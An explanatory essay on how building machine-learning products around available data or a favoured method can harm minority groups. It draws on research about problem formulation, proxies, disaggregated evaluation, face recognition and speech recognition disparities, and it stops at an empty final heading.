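# How building products around available data or a favoured method can harm minority groups, and what is proposed against it

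## What data-first and method-first development mean

A machine-learning product is software whose behaviour comes partly from examples and partly from rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use such products to screen loan applications, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, employers to sort job applicants, and welfare offices to pick claims for investigation. People can decide what a product will do from different starting points, such as the available data or a favoured method.

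In data-first development, a team chooses what to build according to the data it already has. In method-first development, it chooses a technique, such as a language model, and then looks for a use for it. Needs-first development starts from what people need, both those who will use the product and those whose treatment will depend on it. Projects often mix these approaches. The worry is that data and techniques both fit some people better than others, so a product built around them may treat minority groups worse or not work for them at all.

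### How a model learns from records

Developers train a model by giving a program many past cases and letting it adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The facts about each case, such as a patient's age or number of visits, are called features, and the outcome the model learns to predict is called the target variable. The trained model uses the features of a new case to produce a prediction, often a score, and the organisation decides how high the score must be before it acts.

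Organisations often have no record of the thing they care about, so developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes its place. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants "good" sales staff. Nobody has measured how good or how personable past employees were, but the firm has their sales figures, so the task becomes predicting an applicant's sales. Turning a broad aim into a specific prediction task is called problem formulation.

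A proxy can fit one group worse than another. Some policing software treats arrests as a proxy for crime, although arrests are a racially biased record of it, and a well-known US health-care algorithm used the cost of care as a proxy for medical need. Label bias is a systematic gap between the recorded outcome and the thing it stands for, where the gap differs between groups. Passi and Barocas point out that ordinary testing will miss it. The test cases usually carry the same faulty labels as the training cases, so a high score means only that the model predicts the label well.

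### One clinic, three starting points

Suppose a clinic has enough staff time to telephone some of its patients each month, and has to decide which.

A data-first team starts with the data it already has, such as five years of a clinic's appointment records. An analyst looks for something in them to predict, sees that every record shows whether the patient turned up, and builds a model of missed appointments. Staff then call the patients with the highest scores. People who never managed to book, perhaps because the booking line operates in only one language, are not in the records, so the model will never identify them for a call.

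A method-first team starts with a general-purpose model, a large model that its developer trained on broad data and other companies adapt for many products. At a clinic that has already paid for access to one, the staff discuss what it could do, then have it read doctors' notes and rank patients by how worrying the notes are. Notes may be shorter for consultations that went through an interpreter, which would give the model less information about those patients.

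A needs-first team asks patients, receptionists and people who have stopped coming what goes wrong between visits. It might learn that some patients with diabetes drop out of contact after a change of medicine because the letter about it comes in a language they do not read. A model or a list of uncollected prescriptions could help to find these patients, and a translated letter might make most of the calls unnecessary. *Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Computing Research Association, recommends that teams begin "not with AI as the assumed solution" but with an understanding of the problem, and that they explore solutions, with or without AI, with the people concerned.

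Starting from data is common in real projects. *Machine learning 2.0* (2018), which draws on projects with large companies such as the bank BBVA and General Electric, reports that new projects usually begin with the question "Is this predictable using our data?" *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised* (2020), a study of the Dutch bank ING, describes two ways a project can start. In an "innovation push", somebody in the bank brings a problem and a team looks for a suitable technique. In a "technology push", a team finds new data or a set of techniques that might be of value and looks for a problem to solve with them. Both routes led to a written problem statement and a discussion of whether machine learning was appropriate, so a team that starts from data can still ask whether a product is needed before building it.

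General-purpose models have made the method-first route much easier. Park, Forlizzi and Zimmerman (2025), in *Exploring the Innovation Opportunities for Pre-trained Models*, note that a team no longer has to collect data and build a model before it can try an idea. They first worked this way themselves, building prototypes for tasks at which they assumed the models would succeed, such as scanning CVs, classifying messages and giving feedback on posters. All the prototypes failed, for technical or ethical reasons or because the researchers doubted that users would accept the results. Models have improved a great deal since, so the technical failures are weaker evidence now than the others.

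### Technology-centred and user-centred innovation

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, summarise how design researchers distinguish technology-centred from user-centred innovation. Technology-centred innovation begins with what a model can do or what data are available, and the team repeatedly builds and tests a minimal working product. User-centred innovation begins with the needs, preferences and behaviour of a target group of users. Technology-centred teams can be fairly sure that their product is feasible, but designers who join them struggle to come up with ideas that suit the users. User-centred teams get a more usable product, but they sometimes settle on an idea that nobody can build or a problem that doesn't need AI. Some researchers try to combine the strengths of both, for instance through matchmaking, which pairs known capabilities with possible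 uses.

In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) use a related distinction from the designer Bill Buxton, between "making the right thing" and "making the thing right". They argue that much work on responsible AI has gone into improving existing systems, when some ethical problems lie in the problem formulation itself and call for a fundamental redesign. On that view, the clinic's appointments model could be the wrong model to build even if it were accurate for every group.

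Machine-learning research has a similar divide. *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues, 2024) contrasts methods-driven research, which judges algorithms on standard test datasets, with application-driven research, which starts from a practical problem. A methods-driven researcher would treat both labelling land cover in satellite pictures and identifying animals in photographs as image classification. In use, the land-cover system has to be efficient enough to run over large areas, and the animal system may need to report how unsure it is. Rolnick and colleagues think the field needs both kinds of research and undervalues the application-driven kind.

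It is less clear how often teams start from the model. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021) reports interviews at 28 organisations. Thirteen built the model first and fitted a product around it, thirteen added a model to an existing or planned product, and two did both at once. *The Product Beyond the Model* (2023) counted 16 product-first and 7 model-first projects among 30 open-source products, though the model came first in every product where it was the core. These categories only roughly match the ones above, because a team that adds a model to an existing product may never have asked anyone what they need. In the interviews, only two people on model teams said they had received any fairness requirements.

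Passi and Barocas show in more detail how available data can reshape an aim. One of them spent six months as a data scientist inside a large US company. One of the company's subsidiaries, "CarCorp", sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and it wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The business team defined a good lead for a dealer as a person whom that dealer would finance. Predicting this required records of dealers' decisions, which few dealers shared. But CarCorp had an approximate credit score for about a tenth of its leads. Since the crucial threshold was 500 according to market wisdom, the task became predicting who scored above 500. The model did little better than chance on the cases near the threshold, and the company halted the project.

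If the change of target had worked, it would have affected borrowers. Under the original plan, nearly everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer, while under the later one, a person with a score below 500 might never have reached any. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that the original plan was fairer, because a model trained on dealers' past decisions would also have learned the dealers' prejudices. Their stronger finding is that cost and the supply of data decided the choice, and nobody on the project explicitly debated its ethics.

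### Users and affected people

CarCorp's customers in that case were the dealers, not the borrowers. Most of the systems that raise concerns about minorities are likewise used by one group of people to make decisions about another. In a welfare office, a caseworker uses a model that flags possible fraud, and the claimant suffers when the model is wrong. The caseworker may be quite satisfied with a tool that shortens the working day, and a study of users would record that satisfaction.

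The EU AI Act distinguishes those who use an AI system from those it affects. *Article 3* defines a "deployer" as a person or body, including a public authority, that uses an AI system under its authority, and mentions "affected persons" separately without defining them. *Recital 13* adds that the use may affect people other than the deployer. Researchers use several terms for these people. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) separates decision makers, who work alongside a system, from decision subjects, who live with the result and may struggle to contest it when the decision maker has no incentive to take their side. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) uses "indirect stakeholders", a term from an older school of design, for people a system can affect even though they never interact with it.

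"Affected people" is the simplest term for everyone whose treatment depends on a product, including its users. The group can be very large. For a medical system, it includes patients, their families, insurers and hospital administrators. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that there is no formula for deciding whom to put first, and suggests that designers consider who has little say in the design and who is most likely to be harmed. User-centred innovation therefore falls short of needs-first development when a product affects people who don't use it.

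### Judged wrongly, or left out

When a model selects people, a false positive is a person it wrongly selects, and a false negative is a person it wrongly passes over. Which error causes the harm depends on the product. A false positive at the clinic leads to a needless phone call to a patient, but at the welfare office it can lead to an investigation of a claimant.

Suppose the clinic's model scores 1,000 patients, and staff later work out who had really needed a call.

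| | Majority-language patients | Minority-language patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 |
| Needed a call | 200 | 50 |
| Selected by the model | 200 | 20 |
| False positives | 50 | 5 |
| False negatives | 50 | 35 |
| Selection rate | 25% | 10% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The model is right about 860 of the 1,000 patients, but it misses 70% of the minority-language patients who needed a call, compared with 25% of the others. Only a disaggregated evaluation, which measures performance separately for each group, reveals this gap.

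The selection rate is the share of a group that the model selects. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, here 10% / 25% = 0.4. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) requires both figures in a hiring tool's yearly bias audit, which is a structured check of whether outcomes or errors differ between groups. The impact ratio does not measure whether the people selected needed or deserved it. If the clinic's model had picked 50 minority-language patients, none of whom needed a call, the ratio would still have been 1.

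Everyone in the table at least received a score. *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (Tucker, 2025) argues that policymakers have neglected the people who do not. Tucker compares them to a driver in a tunnel, whose satnav cannot place the car without a signal, however good its map. A lender's model may return nothing for an applicant who has no credit history or stable address, and an audit of approval rates by race would not count that person. Burnham's summary of Tucker's proposal, *How algorithmic data deserts exclude consumers*, notes that a person can at least challenge a biased score.

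Tucker's term covers data that is missing when a prediction is made. In a wider sense, exclusion also includes products that run but do not work for a group, such as a voice system that cannot recognise speech in a particular accent. The two harms can call for opposite remedies, because collecting more data about people may bring them into a lending system but may also expose them to a fraud model.

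### Who counts as a minority

International law has no agreed definition of a minority. According to *Who are minorities?*, a guide from the United Nations System Staff College (UNSSC), states usually recognise groups that share an ethnicity, culture, religion or language and are typically not dominant in society. The United Nations Special Rapporteur on minority issues works with national or ethnic, religious and linguistic minorities, and neither list includes disabled people.

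In machine learning the word has to cover more groups, because models are trained to keep their average error low and a small group barely affects the average. If a model errs on 10% of 980 patients and on half of the remaining 20, its overall error rate is 10.8%. Disabled people are numerous taken together, but their circumstances vary so much that any one of them may resemble few others in the data. The Inclusive Design Research Centre, whose director chaired the committee behind Accessibility Standards Canada's national standard *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), says the standard is urgent because disabled people are so diverse and AI systems favour statistical averages. The same reasoning applies to anyone else who is rare in a particular dataset, such as women in the records of a firm that has mostly hired men. Small groups can also be left out of audit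 results. New York's rule lets an auditor omit a category from the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, provided that the auditor gives a reason and publishes the group's size and selection rate.

### Where the disagreements lie

People who accept that these harms occur still disagree about what to do. Some defend starting from available data or a known method because they think useful products would not get built otherwise. Others would change the method or repair the data so that it represents everyone. Others think the problem is usually the target variable and would change what the model predicts. Advocates of participatory design want affected people to help make design decisions, while advocates of inclusive design want to start from the people whom standard products fail. Some critics hold that certain systems should not exist.

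Much of this depends on where the harm comes from. Better records will help if the clinic's problem is missing records, but they won't fix a model that predicts the wrong thing. It also depends on whether careful practice removes the harm, or whether a team can test, correct and consult and still end up with a system that treats some groups worse. Finally, it depends on what the system is compared with. If the clinic gives up its model, a receptionist, who also makes mistakes, will go back to deciding whom to ring.

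## The case for starting from available data or a known method

The clinic could collect better data before it built anything. For several months, nurses could record whether a phone call would have helped each patient, and a model could learn to predict that instead of missed appointments. This would take nurses' time, and an analyst might still find that nothing in the records predicts their answers. The appointment data already exist, and the analyst can soon tell whether they are useful. The case for data-first development is that most organisations face a choice like this, and a team that insists on ideal data will often build nothing.

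### What tailor-made data costs

Small organisations have the most trouble paying for data. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people, most of them at startups. Two were the technology chiefs of language-learning companies, whose users expected translations at least as good as Google Translate's. The companies lacked the data, computing power and expertise to match it and could not afford to pay Google for access. Both companies made their own datasets from material that users provided and staff labelled, and both reduced what their products would do.

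Companies like these could now start from a general-purpose model and skip much of that work, which strengthens the case for method-first development. But a general-purpose model doesn't include records of what happened to a particular hospital's patients or school's pupils, so a team that wants to predict those outcomes still depends on existing records.

Collecting data can also burden the people it describes. A data scientist at an online learning platform wanted to know whether new lesson content helped weak readers, but had proper test scores from only a small fraction of schools. More testing would have taken time out of a crowded school calendar, and the data scientist would not have recommended it even if it had been possible. Performance in an early lesson predicted test scores reasonably well in the schools that had them, so the team used it as a proxy for reading ability everywhere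 else. By that measure, the new content helped a great deal. However, the team could check the proxy only in schools with scores, which may not resemble the rest.

### How data scientists make do

The reading proxy comes from *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), a study based on interviews with 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they choose target variables. Textbook measurement starts with a concept, designs a test for it and then collects data. The interviewees mostly started with a target that their data allowed, then repeatedly checked it for problems and revised it. Guerdan and colleagues call this bricolage, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making things out of whatever is at hand.

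The data scientists balanced five criteria:

- validity, or how well the target captures what the team means to measure
- predictability, or how accurately a model can predict it
- simplicity, or how easily the team can explain and maintain it
- portability, or how well it transfers to other places and institutions
- resources, or what it costs to build and run

When a target did badly on one of these, they had several ways to change it. One was to swap it for another target. A health researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict from the available data, and changed to kidney function. But some of the model's inputs were kidney measurements closely related to the new target, so it was unclear whether the model was really predicting anything. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but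 would have worried more in a clinic. CarCorp's move from dealers' decisions to credit scores was also a swap.

Another way is composing, which combines several outcomes into one target. A data scientist who wanted to measure new college students' "academic work ethic" built a model that predicted their school grades from their admissions test scores, and counted students whose grades were lower than predicted as having a poor work ethic. The measure matched later records of who stayed and graduated, which is some evidence that it captured something real. But that might not have been work ethic, since a student who spent every evening looking after younger siblings could show the same gap.

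Guerdan and colleagues think forcing this work into a strict plan would be a mistake. A team often learns what its data can support only by working with the data, though some researchers want teams to settle on the target before they train any model. The data scientist at the learning platform said that with unlimited data the team would have collected test results, in which case it would have had no reason to try the early lesson.

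The interviews also show how this flexibility can go wrong. Several participants had firm cut-offs for predictive performance. One would not go ahead with a model unless it had at least a 0.7 probability of ranking a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not. Guessing would score 0.5. None had a comparable cut-off for validity, and in several projects the team relaxed its standard of validity to get a simpler or more accurate model. Guerdan and colleagues call this "standard erosion" and suggest that teams set a minimum for every criterion before they begin.

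A team that starts from its data can also drop a project when the data prove unsuitable. One participant had built a model to find patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. But doctors had ordered those tests for people who already looked ill, while the clinic meant to use the model on everyone who came in. The team could not find a way round this and dropped the project. Only this one of the 15 participants' accounts ended with a project dropped because of a flaw in the target or data, so the study gives little reason to think that data-first teams usually stop in such cases.

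### Knowing early what can be built

Another argument for starting from data or a technique is that the team finds out early whether its idea will work. One of Hopkins and Booth's interviewees worked at a shopping company whose managers believed that customers looked at wedding dresses, then honeymoons, then things for children. The managers wanted to predict when a customer was starting on this path, but the machine-learning team could not find it in the data. The interviewee thought the data might have lacked the necessary context, but also that fewer people might live this way than the managers supposed. A team that had relied on the managers' account of customers' needs could have built a product around a stereotype.

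Teams that start from needs also tend to propose things that are hard to build. In *Creating Design Resources to Scaffold the Ideation of AI Concepts* (2023), Yildirim, Oh and colleagues gave ten design students descriptions of the users of a ride-hailing service and a holiday-rental service and the problems those users had, then asked for ideas that used AI. Several students proposed predicting which customers would cancel. Cancellations are a real problem for drivers and hosts, but they are too uncertain to predict well. Almost none of the students' ideas would have been easy to build. Showing the students slides about what AI can do made their ideas more varied but not better.

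The same researchers then ran two workshops with intensive-care doctors and nurses, data scientists and designers. In the first, the clinicians described their problems and the group looked for solutions. Almost every idea was hard to build. One was a system to find the right dose of sedative for a patient on a ventilator, where too little causes pain and too much risks delirium. The second workshop began with examples of AI that already worked outside medicine, and the group looked for places in the unit where something similar would help. This time the group came up with more modest ideas, including a system to predict which medicines the current patients would need so that staff could order them in advance.

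This supports the view only moderately. The groups rated their own ideas, neither workshop included patients, and the second workshop may have gone better partly because it came second. The second workshop also included clinicians who could say what would be useful, so it is evidence more for combining the two approaches than for starting from the technology alone.

### Matchmaking

In matchmaking, a team starts with a technical capability that works and searches systematically, across many fields, for the customers who would benefit most from it. Sara Bly and Elizabeth Churchill described this approach in 1999 as "technology in search of users". For example, a speech recogniser that gets about one word per sentence wrong would be a poor choice for court records but useful for voicemail, because most people would otherwise have no transcript.

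The search can turn up uses that nobody planned. Park and colleagues point out that models first designed for translation turned out to be able to write computer code. The search also lets a team avoid harm by passing over uses where mistakes are serious. A team that starts from a dataset has less freedom to choose. Yildirim and colleagues observe that a dataset usually comes with a particular field and set of users, so a hospital with intensive-care records cannot use them to build a product for farmers.

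A newer form, Matchmaking for AI, involves people who have the problem. Liu, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Human-centered NLP Fact-checking*, tried it with 22 professional fact-checkers. Fact-checkers had adopted few of the many language tools researchers had proposed, because the tools did not suit their work or values. In the sessions, fact-checkers, designers and researchers worked out together which needs technology should address, then thought of possible solutions. Jung and colleagues say this approach reduces the risk that a product will not work or that users will reject it, but does not address the financial and ethical risks. The sessions did not include the people whose statements a fact-checking tool would flag.

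### Forty features that companies use

Yildirim and colleagues also collected 40 AI features, such as spam filters, route planners and crop monitoring, from 14 fields. They looked for features that appeared in many companies' products, because this suggested they were technically possible and could pay for themselves. For 25 of the 40, they judged that moderate performance, roughly below 90% accuracy, was enough for users to find the feature useful. A step counter, for example, can miscount and still show that its owner walked more today than yesterday.

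If this is right, designers who look only for hard problems that need near-perfect models are missing many easier products. Imperfect data would also be less worrying, because a model trained on them may be good enough. However, the ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they counted a feature as successful if it was common. Their list includes résumé screening and risk assessment in child welfare. Many organisations use these systems, but wide use does not show how well they treat applicants or families. The researchers also set the bar for accuracy at the lowest level at which users would find the feature useful, and the users of a résumé-screening tool are recruiters, not applicants.

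### Whether it works as business

The view promises that useful products will get built, so a high rate of failed projects would count against it on its own terms. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail. RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* describes five causes:

- leaders misunderstand or fail to explain the problem they want solved
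- engineers pursue new technology for its own sake
- the organisation lacks suitable data
- it has not invested in the infrastructure to run the system
- the problem is too hard for current AI

One of its recommendations to industry is to focus on the problem and not the technology.

The first two causes support the objection to data-first and method-first development, and the second describes a bad method-first project almost exactly. But a team that first checked its data and what existing models could do would be more likely to avoid the third and fifth causes. RAND also found that many leaders were unprepared for the time and cost of acquiring and cleaning data, which is close to what the view's defenders say. The interviews do not show how common each cause is, and Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* notes that most participants were non-managerial engineers, who may have been more inclined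 to blame their leaders.

The evidence for critics' frequent claim that 80 or 85% of AI projects fail is weaker than it looks. Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* attributed the 80% figure to RAND's research, but RAND was citing earlier estimates, as ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* made clear. UQ Business School's *Question the hype* presents 80% as a fact after two researchers reviewed academic papers, articles, blog posts and podcasts. Jung and colleagues wrote in 2025 that about 85% of AI initiatives currently fail, and cited four works. One is a 2018 blog post by the software company BMC about a prediction by Gartner, a market research firm, that up to 85% of AI projects would "not deliver". That prediction doesn't show how many projects went on to fail or how many are failing now.

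Even a firm figure for the failure rate would prove little. It would probably include the coeliac project, although stopping that project was the right decision. Projects would also need to be separated by how they began, because the overall rate could be high even if needs-first projects failed as often as the others.

Some recent evidence suggests that companies building on general-purpose models often start from the technology. Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* describes companies that hire AI developers and give them large budgets to look around the business for problems to solve with AI. Arvind Karunakaran, who studies these projects at Stanford, says that many fail or deliver less than promised. The professionals in Jung and colleagues' study said that they seldom brainstormed new product ideas, which left the researchers wondering who did. None of these sources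 measures how common it is to start from the technology. Developers who go round a company asking about problems are also doing something close to matchmaking, and could come to understand their colleagues' needs well.

Sales are not much help in judging the results. Park and colleagues did not use commercial products as examples of success, because investors were paying for many of them and companies were selling them below cost to win customers. They instead studied 85 applications from research papers. The applications usually addressed a real user need, but the papers rarely considered whether the applications could make money.

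### What the view would have to show

The arguments so far are about whether products get built and whether their users find them useful. A product can pass both tests and still treat a minority badly, and a feature that needs only moderate accuracy can reach it while failing most members of a small group. To answer the charge of harm, a defender has to show that the errors that come from making do do not fall mainly on small groups. (Whether the people whom the product replaces made worse errors is a separate comparison.)

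Guerdan and colleagues' interviews give some reason to doubt that teams would notice. None of the five criteria concerns differences between groups. The coeliac model's accuracy figures looked good, and the team learned of the problem only because one member happened to read biostatistics and asked where the test results came from. Teams also decide how much is at stake. The data scientist at the learning platform accepted a rough proxy because the result would guide changes to lessons, but would have been stricter about university admissions. That distinction seems reasonable, but it depends on the team recognising how a mistake would harm other people.

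The view is therefore most convincing for products like the medicine-ordering system, where staff can easily correct a mistake and no patient has to prove that the model was wrong. For résumé screening or child welfare, a defender would need a disaggregated evaluation, minimum standards that the team set beforehand, and a willingness to drop the project if it fell short. Data collected for another purpose may not allow such an evaluation. If the clinic never recorded which language its patients speak, or has only a dozen patients who speak a particular one, it cannot tell from those records how often its model is wrong for them.

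## The case that unrepresentative data is the cause and better data the remedy

If a clinic has only a dozen patients who speak a particular language, its model has only a dozen examples of such patients to learn from. Many researchers and product teams see such gaps in the data as the main way that data-first development harms minorities. On this view, a product's method and purpose are often sound, but the records contain too little about some groups or leave them out. They propose collecting better records and testing the product on people from every group.

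### How a gap in the records becomes a gap in performance

Organisations mostly hold records about people they already serve. The clinic's appointment data come from patients who managed to book, and a voice assistant's recordings come from people who keep using it. If the assistant often misunderstands a group, people in that group may stop using it and supply even fewer recordings. Teams do not always correct for this. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 people who work on machine-learning products at ten major companies. One data scientist said of new data, "If it is available to us, we ingest it."

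A model's estimates are less reliable for groups with fewer records. Suppose the clinic has 9,500 records of majority-language patients and 500 of minority-language patients, and 20% of each group needed a call. An estimate of a proportion p from n records will typically be off by about √(p(1 − p)/n), its standard error. That is 0.4 percentage points for the larger group and 1.8 for the smaller one. A model also divides patients into much smaller groups. With ten equal age bands, it has 950 majority-language records in each band but only 50 minority-language ones. Its estimate for a minority-language band could easily fall between 9% and 31%, while a majority-language estimate would nearly always fall between 17% and 23%.

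The larger group also dominates when the two groups follow different patterns. Suppose that among patients who have not visited for a year, 10% of majority-language patients need a call, since most are well, but 60% of minority-language patients do, since many could not book. A model with no information about which language a patient speaks will give all these patients the same estimate. If 95% of them speak the majority language, the estimate will be 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 60% = 12.5%, which is nearly right for majority-language patients and far too low for minority-language patients. With equal numbers of records from each group, it would be 35%, which is wrong for both. More data would reduce the noise in the age bands, but here the model also needs a feature that distinguishes the two groups.

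Ordinary testing can miss both problems, because teams usually set aside part of the same data as a test set. If the clinic holds back a fifth of its records, it will test the model on 1,900 majority-language patients and 100 minority-language ones. A model that is correct for 95% of the first group and 70% of the second will be correct for 1,875 of the 2,000 patients, or 93.8%. If it were correct for 95% of both groups, it would score 95%, so its worse performance on minority-language patients lowers the overall score by just over one percentage point.

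### People with no record

A new immigrant who applies for a loan may have repaid debts abroad for years and still have no credit file in the new country. The lender's system might return no score, and the lender might then refuse the application or ask a member of staff to decide. The system might instead fill the blanks with average values and score the applicant as a typical customer, or it might treat the empty file as a sign of risk. In these last two cases the missing data is harder to notice, because the applicant appears to have been assessed like anyone else.

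Giving minority records more weight cannot help someone who has no record. The lender needs another source of information, such as rent payments, or a different way to decide whether to lend.

Research on people with thin credit files, which contain few entries, offers some of the best evidence that data can be the main problem. In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that US credit scores predicted default less accurately for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because their files contained less useful information rather than because the scoring model fitted them badly. Using an economic model of the mortgage market, not a trial, they estimated that equally precise scores would cut the disparities in mortgage approvals by about half and leave the rest in place.

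### Face analysis

The best-known study of unrepresentative data is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guessed whether a face was a man's or a woman's. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one existing test set and 86% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test set from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They grouped the faces by skin type instead of race. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), Wang, Yin and colleagues explain that racial labels change over time and between places, and that people with the same label can look very different.

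| Share of faces given the wrong gender | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |

A follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. Amazon's product, which the first study had not covered, had an error rate of 31% for the same group. Microsoft said it had expanded its training and test data and also improved the classifier. The quick improvement fits the view that unrepresentative data caused the errors, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from better data and how much from other changes.

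### Face recognition

Face recognition software, unlike software that guesses gender, scores how similar two photographs are and treats them as showing the same person if the score is above a threshold. In 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, found that most of the algorithms it tested differed in accuracy between groups. Many produced more false matches for Asian faces than for white ones, but some algorithms developed in Asia did not have a large gap. NIST thought their training data might explain this.

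A small difference in false match rates can matter a great deal when software compares one photograph with a whole database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the example of a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of women and one in 10 million pairs of men, and never matches a woman with a man. A search for a woman who is not in the database will produce 20,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.2 false matches on average, which is 25 times the 0.008 for a man, even though the database contains fewer women.

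NIST's latest tests use photographs of about 650,000 people and a database of about 350,000. With one program NIST gives as an example, searches for West African women who were not in the database returned somebody else about 19 times as often as the same searches for East European women. With another, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times that for East European women. The database held more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which explains only a small part of the gap. With a third program, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. An organisation can therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing its software carefully.

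NIST attributes the gaps in false matches to developers not training the algorithms on diverse data and not training them to make false matches equally rare across groups. Only the first reason is purely about data. The opposite error, failing to match two photographs of the same person, often has a simpler cause. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* points to poor lighting of dark skin and to cameras not adjusted for very tall or short people. A better camera setup could help people affected by these problems more than a larger training set.

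Grother (2026), one of the NIST scientists who run these tests, says in his talk *Face Recognition* that recognition software has become much more accurate since 2017. But his charts still include an algorithm that wrongly matched about one in 16 East Asian women who were not in the database.

### Two tests of British police systems

British police use face recognition to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The figures below are for searches at four thresholds, from strict to loose.

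| Threshold | Correct person found | Wrong person returned: everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false-match rate is 2.7% overall but 9.9% for Black women. The test included only 60 Black women, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%, but even the lower figure is far above the rate for white people. A stricter threshold of 0.90 removes the false matches but creates a smaller gap in how often the software finds the correct person. It did so in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people.

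A false match here puts people whose photographs are already in the database at risk, since they may become suspects. Which of them are wrongly matched also depends on whom the police search for, and the National Physical Laboratory calculated that this could have a larger effect on the mix than the software's bias.

Measuring the gap did not immediately lead to a remedy. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces persuaded officials to let them keep using the biased version after complaining that a more accurate one gave them fewer potential suspects. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, Britain's data regulator, said it was disappointed that nobody had told it of the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The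 Home Office said it had since bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

A later test of a different system shows why that phrase needs care. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers software that checks passers-by against a watchlist. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, only three of the same 401 volunteers set off a false alert, even with a watchlist of 180,000 images. None of the three was white. Even if the software treated every group alike, chance alone would produce that result about one time in five, so the test shows that false alerts are rare at this threshold but not whether a gap between groups exists. At a threshold of 50 or lower, the differences between groups were statistically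 significant. Computer Weekly reported a similar pattern in an earlier test of software from NEC, which produced more false matches for Black people at low thresholds.

### Speech recognition

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used the usual measure, the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. The average rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap remained when both groups said identical short phrases, so differences in grammar or vocabulary could not explain it. They thought the systems had learned from too few recordings of Black speakers, and recommended more varied training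 data.

Later systems make fewer mistakes overall, but some gaps have persisted. In *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR* (2024), Graham and Roll found that Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, was more accurate for American accents than for British or Australian ones, and more accurate for native speakers than for people who had learned English later.

The strongest support for collecting more data comes from work on speech impairments. The Speech Accessibility Project, which the University of Illinois runs with several technology companies, records people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy. A competition in 2025 gave research teams more than 400 hours of these recordings, from over 500 people. Twelve of the 22 teams did better than an older version of Whisper, a speech recognition model, and the best had a word error rate of about 8%. The new recordings were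 not the only possible reason for the improvement, because the teams also changed their models in other ways. The other ten teams failed to beat Whisper even with the recordings.

Extra recordings may not be enough to fix some errors. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that Whisper sometimes transcribed whole phrases that nobody had said. This happened in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and 1.2% of recordings of other people. Long pauses seemed to trigger these errors, and people with aphasia pause more. More recordings with pauses might help, but so might a recogniser that does not generate text during silence.

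### What the remedies achieve

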